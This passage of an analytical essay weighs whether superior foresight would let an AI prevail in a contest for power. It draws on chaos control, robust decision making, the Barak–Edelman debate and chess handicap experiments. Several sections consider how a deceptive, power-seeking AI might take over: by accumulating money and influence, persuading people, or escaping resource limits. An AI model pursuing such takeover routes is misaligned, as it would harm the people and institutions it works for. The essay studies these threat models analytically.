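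They ran each version of the experiment 40 times, for 8,000 steps (about 107 loops) per run, and counted a run as a success only if nature never left its wing. These results are for forecasts four loops long.

| Size of each nudge | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

The nudges that worked best were tiny. In the successful runs, they moved nature by about 0.6 per step, compared with a typical measurement error of 1.4 in each variable. Forecasts reaching only four loops ahead were enough to keep nature in place for more than a hundred loops. But the controller rarely succeeded when the forecasts were shorter than about 2.5 loops. Miyoshi and Sun point out that a switch takes about 2.3 loops on average, which may be the minimum useful forecast.

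Many of the small nudges seemed to fail, because the system still switched wings as forecast. Yet when Miyoshi and Sun left those nudges out, the success rate fell significantly. Nudges that didn't prevent a switch on their own had been adding up, which is close to how small gains work in the steady-advantage argument. With nudges above 0.2, however, leaving out the unnecessary and unsuccessful ones improved control.

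Better measurements didn't always help. A controller that could observe only one of the three variables had almost three times the error in its estimate of the system's true state, but it succeeded in all 40 runs with nudges of 0.05. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), which repeats the experiment with a different control method, suggests a likely reason. Miyoshi and Sun's method needs some forecasts that switch wings and some that don't, and very similar forecasts may not include both kinds.

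The experiment is far from controlling real weather. The model has only three variables, and the controller's forecasts used the same equations as the system it was controlling. Later studies tried harder cases. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger model that the controller could only partly observe. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026), a machine-learning controller returns an eight-variable version of that model to near its original behaviour after the forces driving it change. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) describes the first attempt to use this kind of control on a simulated tropical cyclone. All of these studies used simulations, and none included an opponent.

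### What a fallback is worth

A planner that can't control events can still prepare for them to go wrong. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and each stage works only if a forecast is correct, which happens 90% of the time. If the forecasts are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each stage also has a fallback that works 90% of the time and fails independently of the original, a stage fails only when both fail, which happens 1% of the time. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. To do as well without fallbacks, the planner would need forecasts that were right 99% of the time.

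A planner with worse forecasts can still be more likely to succeed if its plan has fallbacks. If forecasts are right 95% of the time and there are no fallbacks, a plan that needs all ten of its stages to work succeeds 60% of the time. With 80% forecasts and an equally reliable fallback at each stage, it succeeds 66% of the time. This supports the claim that sturdy plans can beat clever ones, but the sturdier plan may well be the rival's. Governments and large companies have spare suppliers, reserves and deputies, which an AI with few resources may be unable to obtain.

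The fallbacks also have to fail for different reasons than the original plans. Suppose that 3 of the 10 percentage points of risk at each stage come from an event that would defeat the fallback too. The plan's chance of success then falls from 90% to 70%. An AI would have this problem if it based both its plans and its fallbacks on the same mistaken picture of its rival.

### Robust decision making

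To choose fallbacks, a planner needs some idea of what could go wrong. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), of the American research organisation RAND, developed a method called *robust decision making*. It is designed for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely different events are or which outcomes are best.

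Analysts use a computer to test a plan in hundreds to millions of imagined futures. They look for what the futures where it fails have in common, then change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one. In practice, such a plan often changes as new information arrives. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global economic development and the environment in the 21st century, they found that no fixed strategy was robust.

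*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a Southern California water agency that had written a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and in about 120 of them costs were at least 20% higher than the agency's best estimate. Costs were high mainly when three things happened together: less rain fell, less of it reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

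RAND then tested a version in which the agency took the same first steps, but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and responded if the gap grew too large. That reduced the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with more recycling and storage from the start, which had high costs in 25 futures. Most of the improvement came from replanning, and none of it required a better climate forecast.

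The method can also show which predictions matter. When RAND studied whether federal terrorism insurance would save American taxpayers money, its model had 17 uncertain quantities, but two of them affected the answer most. One was how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. Two government agencies had assumed it would pay nothing, and reached the opposite conclusion from RAND.

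These results don't translate directly into chances of success. The 25 bad futures in the water study could be very likely or very unlikely, because the method deliberately avoids assigning probabilities that nobody knows. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the method to the military's choice of munitions and found a strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures. Unlike a drought, though, an enemy with similar software could search for the futures in which that strategy fails and try to bring one about.

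### How much lookahead is worth

Replanning makes distant forecasts less valuable, because the planner will have better forecasts by the time it needs them. Two mathematical results quantify this effect. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) studies a controller that tries to keep a system close to a target while disturbances push it away. At each step the controller knows the next k disturbances exactly. It makes the best plan for those k steps, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Engineers call this method model predictive control.

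Yu and colleagues compared its costs with those of a controller that knew every future disturbance from the start. Over T steps, the extra cost of the limited lookahead is at most about

$$C\,\left(r^{2k}\,T + 1\right)$$

where C is a constant and r is a number below 1. The value of r is smaller in systems that recover quickly from a disturbance under good control. Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the part that grows with T by r². If r² is one half, 10 steps of lookahead are enough to bring that part down to about 1 over 1,000 steps, and 20 are enough over a million. A more sophisticated controller, which also uses what it knows about how the disturbances are related, can sometimes manage with far less. If it knows that every disturbance will be the same and is unsure only of the direction, seeing one of them is as good as seeing them all.

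The formula holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, within fixed limits, to do as much damage as possible. The result is less useful in a real contest because it assumes the controller sees the adversary's next k moves before acting. The proof also requires a linear system, in which effects are proportional to causes, and a controller that knows how the system works.

*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen 2018), an economics paper published in a journal in 2021, allows the forecasts to be inaccurate. Its decision-maker tries to stay close to a moving target. In each period she incurs a loss that rises with the square of her distance from the target, and another that rises with the square of any change she makes. Sudden changes therefore bring large losses, which ought to make early warnings valuable. She also receives new forecasts for all future periods in each period.

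Millner and Heyen asked how a planner should divide a fixed amount of forecast accuracy between near and distant periods. They found that she should put most of it into forecasts 1 to 4 periods ahead and very little into anything beyond 10, even when changing course was very costly and the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. If they ignored that accurate later forecasts can correct earlier ones, their calculation could instead value distant forecasts more than near ones.

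In their formula for the best decision, the weight on future periods falls quickly. Suppose the penalty for changes is so large that she follows only about a tenth of the target's variation, and that she values each period 5% less than the one before. She then gives her expectation for ten periods ahead about 1/400 of the weight she gives her expectation for the current period.

Both results help the steady-advantage argument by showing that a planner can do very well without seeing far ahead, but its rival can do the same. In the example with r² equal to one half, a rival with 10 steps of lookahead removes all but about a thousandth of the cost that lookahead can remove. An AI with 20 steps could gain at most that last thousandth. If this gave it an edge of a tenth of a percentage point in each round, it would need about 1.6 million rounds to have a 90% chance of winning most of them. Where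 these models apply, an AI would have to get most of its advantage from more accurate short-range forecasts, faster action or better fallbacks.

However, the models may not apply to a struggle for power. In both, larger mistakes do more harm, but the planner can always recover. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of Millner and Heyen's work, contrasts such planners with farmers, who can't change their crops halfway through the season and so need a reliable forecast when they plant. Starting a war is more like planting than like ordering umbrellas every Monday. Millner and Heyen also warn that their conclusions apply less to actors large enough to change the conditions they are trying to predict, and an AI powerful enough to threaten a state would be such an actor.

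### What control requires

Steering a chaotic system takes constant measurement and access. The pinball player with the electromagnet loses control of the ball after missing a few corrections. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers applied this to the fear that an AI could control people's minds. The reader suggested that if human thought is chaotic enough for the AI to need regular contact, "a nature retreat" would be enough to clear someone's mind of its influence.

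The controller also needs a way to act. In the discussion of Heninger's essay, a sceptic argued that an AI can't do much without information and physical equipment, so people can control it by limiting both, much as they can control a fire by limiting its fuel. Another reader replied that people who aren't worried about AI are working hard to give it as many resources as they can.

An opponent makes control much harder. Miyoshi and Sun's tiny nudges worked because nothing was pushing the other way. A rival that watched the same three variables and could push equally hard might cancel each nudge before it had time to grow. But a controller can sometimes be weaker than whatever is disturbing the system. In *Partial control of chaos* (2018), a controller keeps Lorenz's model out of unwanted states with corrections of at most 0.055, against random noise of up to 0.080. This works because the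 controller only has to avoid certain states, not follow a particular path. In an attempted takeover, the defender has this easier task, since it only has to prevent one outcome.

A defender can also make itself hard to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers that the attacker can't see or influence. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each shape at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent that has to choose at the same moment, however intelligent. But Branwen mentions a robot from the Ishikawa laboratory that watches the other player's hand with a high-speed camera and reacts fast enough to cheat. Random choices don't help against that robot, because it doesn't need to predict the move.

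## The case that foresight stops paying at long range

Frequent corrections and good fallbacks help whoever uses them, including the rival. To beat a rival that also replans, an AI needs its extra intelligence to give it an advantage, and sceptics argue that this advantage is very small over the months and years of a struggle for power. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make this case in the most detail in a 2022 essay.

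They expect AI to outdo people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody will build an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years. They doubt only that it would be much better than people at choosing such strategies. Barak told one reader that an AI chief executive need not be worse than a human one, but that it wouldn't dominate human executives the way chess programs dominate human players.

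### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Writing software to a specification, winning a game of chess and choosing stocks to hold for a week are all short-term. Designing a bridge is short-term too, even though the bridge has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it. Taking over the world is also long-term, and might involve founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

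Barak and Edelman then compare two ways for a firm to use AI. An AI adviser suggests one decision at a time, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy more like a queen sacrifice in chess, where the only explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The firm benefits only if it trusts the AI and follows the strategy to the end. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable for a plan with so many branches. They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

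Supporters of the steady-advantage argument can agree with most of this, since they recommend robust plans for much the same reason.

### The shape of the curve

The essay centres on a sketched curve that shows how much skill someone needs to predict an event about as well as anyone could, depending on how far off the event is. The curve rises at first because more distant events take more data and computing power to predict. But many real systems have a prediction horizon, beyond which anyone can match the experts by using a simple baseline. Barak and Edelman compare this to advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. He tells forecasters to avoid questions that a rule of thumb can answer and those on which the best statistical model does no better than chance, and to work on the ones in between.

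Heninger and Johnson correct one step of this argument in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They argue that the benefit of additional intelligence falls at long range, but the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing how to use them is difficult.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day until it is as large as the baseline's error. One forecaster starts with a measurement error 1% of that size, and a better forecaster starts with 0.1%.

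| Days ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error (% of baseline) | Better forecaster's error (% of baseline) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 6.4 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 25.6 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gap between the two forecasters peaks at 90 points between days 6 and 7, when the ordinary forecaster has just lost all foresight and the better one still has plenty. By day 10 the gap has disappeared, and another tenfold improvement in measurement would keep the better forecaster ahead for only 3.3 more days. This supports Barak and Edelman's main claim, but it also shows that a slightly better forecaster should compete in the window of about three days when only its rival is guessing. One reader of the essay made this point about war, where predicting the weather one day further ahead than the enemy could matter a great deal.

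AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman have shown that the difference in skill is smaller than people might expect, but not that it is close to zero. In the example it does reach zero because both forecasters end up using the same baseline, but in practice one of them might have a better baseline. Heninger and Johnson note in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its exact path, and that a superintelligent AI could do this better or find patterns that people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even this advantage may be lost.

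### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence matters less in long-term work, citing data that Dal Bó and colleagues collected on Swedish men. The army tested nearly all of them at about 18 and gave each a cognitive score from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
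|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

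Politicians and chief executives, whose decisions Barak and Edelman regard as longer-term, score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and economists but mostly earn more. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. They find it implausible that companies are choosing the wrong people, given how much those companies pay.

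The same table contains evidence against them, because people in bigger jobs score higher within each kind of leadership. The average score for chief executives rises with company size, from 5.8 to 6.7, and members of parliament score higher than mayors.

The main reply is that companies and voters choose leaders for several traits at once. Heninger and Johnson point out that moderate scores should be expected if intelligence has to compete with something like charisma. Suppose the heads of large companies are the one man in a thousand best suited to the job, and that suitability combines cognitive ability with other, independent traits. On average, these men would be 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. Their average cognitive score, 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, would then imply a correlation of about 0.25 between cognitive ability and suitability. In this model,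 each additional standard deviation of cognitive ability raises suitability by the same amount, so diminishing returns aren't needed to explain the moderate scores. The effect is still small, since it would take four standard deviations of cognitive ability to gain one of suitability.

A larger study of Swedish executives, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018), is consistent with this. It compared the army's measures of male chief executives' cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height with those of other men. The executives differed most from people in other highly skilled professions in noncognitive ability, which the army judged by interview. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three traits combined. Pay rose almost linearly with the traits, which is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some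 level. But the correlations were fairly low, and Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. In a 2014 draft, they calculated that the traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between executives' pay and everyone else's.

The scores may also reflect who wants the job. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggest that many of the cleverest people don't think the pay makes up for the pressure and uncertainty. It also isn't obvious that executives plan further ahead. A commenter on Barak's blog observed that many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election, while mathematicians may work on a programme for decades. The commenter's example was Richard Hamilton's approach to the Poincaré conjecture, which nobody knew would work until Grigori Perelman used it to complete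 a proof.

Christiano called the inference from executives' scores the weakest point in the essay, and Edelman agreed that it might be. Edelman wrote that good evidence on how much intelligence helps with long-term strategy is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty about the essay's thesis. A note on the LessWrong copy says the essay is closer to Barak's views than to Edelman's. Barak defended the data but accepted that he couldn't rule out a sudden change far above the human range, at the equivalent of an IQ of 1,000, though he said he knew of no evidence for one. The data cover only people, so they can't settle that question.

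### Ceilings on skill

Barak and Edelman's horizon is a judgement about how the world usually behaves, but Heninger and Johnson argue that people can prove a limit exists for some tasks. They are responding to the assumption that there is ample "headroom", the gap between what people can do and the best that any intelligence could do. This gap can be small because people already perform almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or because the task is too hard for anyone, as in pinball, where Heninger (2023) calculated a limit of about 12 bounces. Chess lies between these extremes and leaves plenty of headroom.

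Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the proofs have limits. Most of the systems people care about have many variables, which makes it hard to show that they are chaotic. Even when they are, someone may be able to control the chaos or arrange things so that it doesn't matter, so fewer systems are truly unpredictable than are chaotic. Heninger and Johnson also expect any intelligent planner to prefer plans that involve less chaos, as the steady-advantage argument assumes.

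Heninger and Johnson apply the idea of a ceiling to persuasion, which would matter greatly in a takeover. Where the firing of brain cells is chaotic, small errors typically grow large in less than a second. A superintelligent AI therefore couldn't copy someone's brain, try thousands of messages on the copy and send the one that worked, because the copy would soon stop behaving like the original. The AI would need rules of thumb about people, as human persuaders do, and the ceiling on how well those work might be fairly low. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking this against the most effective human brainwashing, but they hadn't done so.

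Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and remark that being cleverer doesn't help much in getting a bone away from a dog. A reader replied that people are much better at it than other dogs, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. The limit on copying brains rules out precise control of one person but still allows a small advantage over many people, such as persuading 52 out of 100 where a rival would persuade 50.

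### How close people are to the limit

The argument from unpredictability is older than either essay. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), by Kaj Sotala, quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argued that uncertainty builds up so quickly in forecasts that beyond some point more computing power doesn't help, and that this puts a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Sotala accepts the limit but argues that its existence doesn't show that people are anywhere near it. He concludes that it does little to restrict what AI could do.

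Sotala's evidence comes mainly from research on human experts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about whether to trust experts, agreed that intuition can be reliable only where there are stable links between what an expert can observe and what happens next. Such links exist in firefighting but are almost absent from long-term political forecasting. They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, the 20th century would surely have been very different, but nobody can know how.

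They put poker and warfare in a separate category because luck plays a large part in both, but good moves still reliably improve the chances of success. The steady-advantage argument needs this kind of situation, although war offers far fewer rounds than poker.

Sotala's evidence also partly supports the sceptics. Experts improve only if they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Weather forecasters do, but intelligence analysts often never learn whether a judgement was correct, and they appear in the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions with poor performance, which Sotala cites. An AI would have the same difficulty learning long-term strategy from experience.

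Barak and Edelman make a similar point about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the system may rarely receive it. With a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, the system completes a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Christiano accepted that this makes complex long-term skills harder to learn, but replied that language models learn a good deal about how the world changes over long periods by predicting the next word. In his view, most long-term planning is short-term reasoning about a long-term question. Barak and Edelman also wrote at a time when reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games, and AI companies have since used it widely to train language models.

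The LessWrong post arguing that chaos alone doesn't rule out superintelligence gives a simplified version of the sceptics' argument: planning requires prediction, chaotic systems are common and can't be predicted, so planning can achieve only so much and a superintelligent AI is impossible. The post objects that the same reasoning would rule out human beings, who exist and often carry out their plans. To show that humanity is safe from a cleverer rival, the argument would have to establish that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, without also ruling out further human progress.

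This objection works against anyone who treats chaos as a complete defence, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that intelligence becomes less useful where things are chaotic. The remaining question is how many useful patterns are left, which neither side has measured. Weather forecasting offers a hint. Forecasts for the next few days have kept improving, so they clearly weren't at the limit before, but the improvement has been roughly linear, and Heninger guesses that sustaining it took exponentially more computing power.

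### Growth that doesn't settle down

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems, such as the weather, stay within fixed bounds. Over time, the probabilities of their possible states settle into a fixed pattern and information about the starting state is lost, so the historical average eventually becomes the best forecast. But wealth and technology have long kept growing without settling into such a pattern. Kosoy wrote that they must have physical limits, but that humanity is far from reaching them, which leaves a lot of room for an AI to plan ahead better than people do.

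Money a company earns in March may still be growing in June, whereas the effect of a warm March day on the temperature is undetectable by then. If one company grows by 6% a year and another by 5%, the first will grow relative to the second by a factor of 1.6 in 50 years and 2.6 in 100, even if nobody forecasts any particular year.

Barak answered that a forecaster can split the future into a predictable part, which a fairly simple baseline captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which in the long run is just noise. Another reader had offered the Sun's remaining lifetime of seven or eight billion years as an example of a reliable long-range prediction. The example fits Barak's answer well, because anyone can look up the figure, so it gives nobody an advantage.

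But a pattern can be simple to use but very hard to discover. Barak and Edelman mention that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to find, although undergraduates can now learn it. Whoever finds such a pattern first has an advantage until others copy it. Barak's answer therefore works best for patterns that are already widely known, and his case depends on new patterns spreading quickly.

He also cited mathematical results on rules with yes-or-no inputs, which he said show that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise. Suppose a planner relies on independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A decision that depends on one fact will be right 90% of the time. If the correct decision flips whenever any one of ten facts changes, it will be right only 55% of the time. But a decision that follows the majority of a large number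 of facts will be right about 80% of the time, even as the number of facts grows. Noise therefore does much more harm to elaborate strategies in which every detail matters than to plans that weigh a lot of evidence.

Kosoy replied that Barak's claim seemed suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She added that the world contains fast and slow processes that affect one another, so a planner can plan for the slowest first and the fastest last. The umbrella firm could choose a warehouse site based on the city's growth, then set its credit limit for the year, and decide each week's order on Monday. Only the weekly order needs a weather forecast. Her suggestion shows how long-term planning can work despite short-term chaos, but it doesn't show that an AI would be much better at it than people, since a rival can also see that the city is growing.

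### Many short rounds

Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for a single long forecast. If no one can predict how a war will affect the world in 20 years, a superintelligent AI can't choose a war for its effects in 20 years. This is weak support for their claim that an AI would have no great advantage in a long contest. The umbrella firm never plans more than two weeks ahead, but its small weekly advantage still adds up over the years.

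Barak's own account of long-term success seems to weaken this step. In the discussion, he wrote that simple strategies can beat very complex ones in a chaotic world, and that a business may sacrifice profit for growth but can't go years without measurable progress. He expected an AI working on its own for long periods to divide its task into small steps, as a self-driving car would when driving from New York to Los Angeles. If success over years consists of many measurable short-term gains, it comes from the kind of work at which he expects AI to excel.

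Another reader used Amazon to illustrate how such gains might arise. The reader estimated that its founder, Jeff Bezos, could read perhaps 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, while an AI could take in about 30 million times as much, including the detailed behaviour of every customer. The AI could use this information to improve prices and advertising, or to notice that two departments should be working together. A company that made such improvements every week for ten years might end up far ahead without needing a ten-year forecast.

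One reader suggested that an AI unable to predict the distant future could gather money and influence, which are useful for almost any goal, until it was strong enough to take over, without first choosing a particular plan for doing so. It might be able to do this even if it were worse than people at long-term planning.

The limit on foresight still matters for decisions that can't be split into short rounds, such as whether to start a war or spend everything on one technology. It also matters in situations too chaotic to predict even a week ahead. In both cases an AI may have to guess, as anyone else would.

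Barak concluded, more mildly, that a deceptive, power-seeking AI no better than people at long-term planning would be one more such actor in a world that already has them. Edelman asked why the AI would be more likely than ambitious people with their own AI tools to take over by gathering resources. The reader who had suggested that route conceded that these people might take over that way too.

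## What games show about steady play, brilliance and material

Games are the easiest place to test the steady-advantage argument, because computers have played people and one another millions of times under fixed rules, with a clear result each time. Barak and Edelman would call chess a short-term task, so success at it can't settle their argument about long-term strategy. But games show whether stronger players win by looking further ahead, making fewer mistakes or having better ideas, and how big a head start the weaker side needs.

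### What deeper search is worth

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that can play with or without lookahead. Without it, the program picks the move that its neural network rates highest, and reaches 1,658 Elo. Lookahead alone raises its rating by almost 1,600 points, to 3,251, when the program runs 100,000 searches per move. These searches take less than five seconds on a home graphics card.

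Most of that gain comes early. Going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 added only 137 points, enough to score about 69% against the 10,000-search version. Good judgement also matters a lot. A smaller copy of the network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches, well below the 3,114 that the full network reached with 10,000.

Older engines had diminishing returns too. According to *The New Chess World Champion*, written around 2015, doubling an engine's speed had once added about 50 Elo points but by then added closer to 30. A 30-point lead gives an expected score of about 54%, the same as the share of points that Federer won. In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, a forum discussion, a participant fitted a curve to results from the engine Houdini. On that curve, looking ahead one more half-move (one move by one side) adds about 85 points at a depth of 10 half-moves and 46 at a depth of 20.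 Each extra half-move also multiplies the number of positions to examine, so the computation needed to gain each point rises steeply.

Seeing slightly further in chess gives a small but dependable edge, though that edge is harder to turn into wins when both sides see very far. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026) reports that the vast majority of games between engines end in draws, as do most correspondence games in which players may consult engines. Deeper analysis has mainly helped Black, who moves second and starts slightly behind, to find defences. A strong defender can apparently be a little worse for a whole game of chess without losing.

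Looking further ahead can make decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) recounts that researchers in the 1980s studied artificial games in which this happens. Dana Nau and colleagues later found that the effect is strongest when there are many possible moves, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the program's scoring method can distinguish only a few levels of quality. The effect is rare in real games, although it occurs in some parts of chess.

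Pokémon battles, which involve both chance and hidden information, are an exception. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) describes a program that ranked 33rd in the world. For each extra turn of lookahead, the program has to predict what the opponent will choose, what hidden properties the opponent's Pokémon have and which random numbers the game will generate. After enough turns, the predicted future is very different from the one that will happen. But the program plays badly with no lookahead, so its designers had to find the right number of turns. Barak and Edelman would expect a company's ten-year strategy to resemble these battles more than chess.

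### Mistakes and masterstrokes

A chess player's rating can be estimated from their moves without knowing the results of their games. Regan and Haworth (2011) did this in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* by using strong engines to evaluate positions from large sets of tournament games. They described skill with two numbers, one for a player's sensitivity to small differences in value between moves and one for the player's consistency in avoiding big mistakes. Higher-rated players lose less value per move on average.

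This supports the view that strength in chess comes mostly from making fewer and smaller errors. It is weaker evidence against brilliance than it looks, though, because the method counts a move that nobody else would have found only as an error avoided. If the move were so deep that the engine missed it, the method would count it as a mistake.

A player can also gain by making the opponent's errors more likely. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) cites research showing that people's errors depend on the difficulty of the position as well as on their skill. If difficult positions increase the weaker player's errors more than the stronger player's, the stronger player should keep the game difficult.

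Engines do seem to play this way. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) treated each position as a network. They linked two pieces if one could capture or defend the other, and linked each piece to any empty square it controlled. They measured tension by the network's largest eigenvalue, which rises as the links become denser. They compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between top engines.

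Tension peaked higher in the human games, often while the players were still following memorised openings. Once they had to think for themselves, they tended to simplify, while the engines kept up the tension for much longer. Among people, total tension over a game rose almost in a straight line with rating, and it also rose when they had more time to think. When Stockfish played itself, tension rose with search depth. Players who moved at random produced even more tension, so it isn't a form of skill. More likely, only strong players can handle the risk. Cerioli and colleagues write that even a small error in a dense position can spread through the network and shift the advantage.

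They also found that games with a winner usually started to diverge from draws around move 15, before tension reached its peak. By then one side typically had a little more space or better-placed pieces. This is more consistent with small gains adding up than with sudden masterstrokes.

The most famous masterstroke by a machine came in Go. In March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played move 37 where professionals would hardly have considered playing. The program estimated that a human player would choose the move about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and the match 4–1.

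AlphaGo was also known for dull moves. Its designers had built it to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so when it was ahead it often gave up points for safety. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. It chose its dull moves and the inspired-looking move 37 in the same way, by picking the move with the best estimated chance of winning. An AI with no special talent for brilliance might therefore still produce brilliant moves now and then, because it considers options that people have stopped considering.

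People can play masterstrokes too. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely as its own move 37, but he lost the match. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game between two engines in April 2025 in which Stockfish's evaluation showed a practically certain win. Its opponent, Leela Chess Zero, gave up its queen to build a fortress, a position the attacker can't break into, and drew after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match. In both matches, a brilliant idea changed the result of one game, but the side that played better on average won overall.

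### What an amateur needs to beat Stockfish

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* gives titotal's 2023 results from playing at odds against Stockfish 14. The engine was rated about 3549, and he estimates his own rating at about 1100. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives him a one in 1.3 million chance, which he thought was too generous.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
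| Queen | Won about 90% (lost 1 game in 10) |
| Two bishops | Won about 50% |
| Rook | Won about 2% (first win after about 50 games) |
| Knight | Lost every game |

Playing Stockfish at queen odds, titotal tried to avoid terrible mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, he started with 39 points against 30. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, he would have 27 against 18, so his lead would grow from 30% to 50%. Stockfish would also have fewer pieces to set traps with.

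An extra rook helped titotal far less than two extra bishops did, though a rook is worth 5 points on that scale and two bishops are worth 6. A rook usually starts the game stuck in a corner and becomes useful only near the end. By the time titotal could use his extra one, Stockfish had usually chipped away most of his lead. Resources that become usable late are worth less against an opponent that gains a little on every move.

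titotal concluded from this that there is always some imbalance in resources that intelligence can't overcome, and that people working with a weaker but controllable AI might defeat a cleverer one. The first conclusion is true in the extreme case, since a lone king can't win. His experiment is less useful for finding the limit, because he was the only human player, he played few games at most handicaps, and the engine didn't adjust its play to his weaknesses.

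It takes skill to use an advantage in material. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight makes up for a rating gap of about 1,000 points when the weaker player is close to the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. It makes up for about 600 points for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway.

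In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level*, Hintze created 420 versions of Stockfish by combining 20 search depths with 21 sets of missing pieces, from none to a queen, bishop and knight together. Each version played every other one 18 times from randomised starting positions. With all its pieces, Stockfish rated about 1,610 Elo at depth 1 and 3,330 at depth 20. Missing pieces generally lowered the ratings of deeper-searching versions less than those of shallower ones.

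This may mean that deep lookahead partly makes up for missing material, though Hintze suggests that some of the effect arises because deep searchers draw more of their games. He also had to stretch and refit the ratings several times, and he calls the results a well-informed hypothesis. A shallow version of Stockfish makes different mistakes from a weak human player, so Kaufman's estimates are probably the better guide for contests between people and machines.

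### An engine that expects mistakes

At queen odds, Stockfish plays as though its opponent were as strong as it is. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish against him by choosing traps he in particular would fall into. Volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project have since built engines that do roughly this against human players in general.

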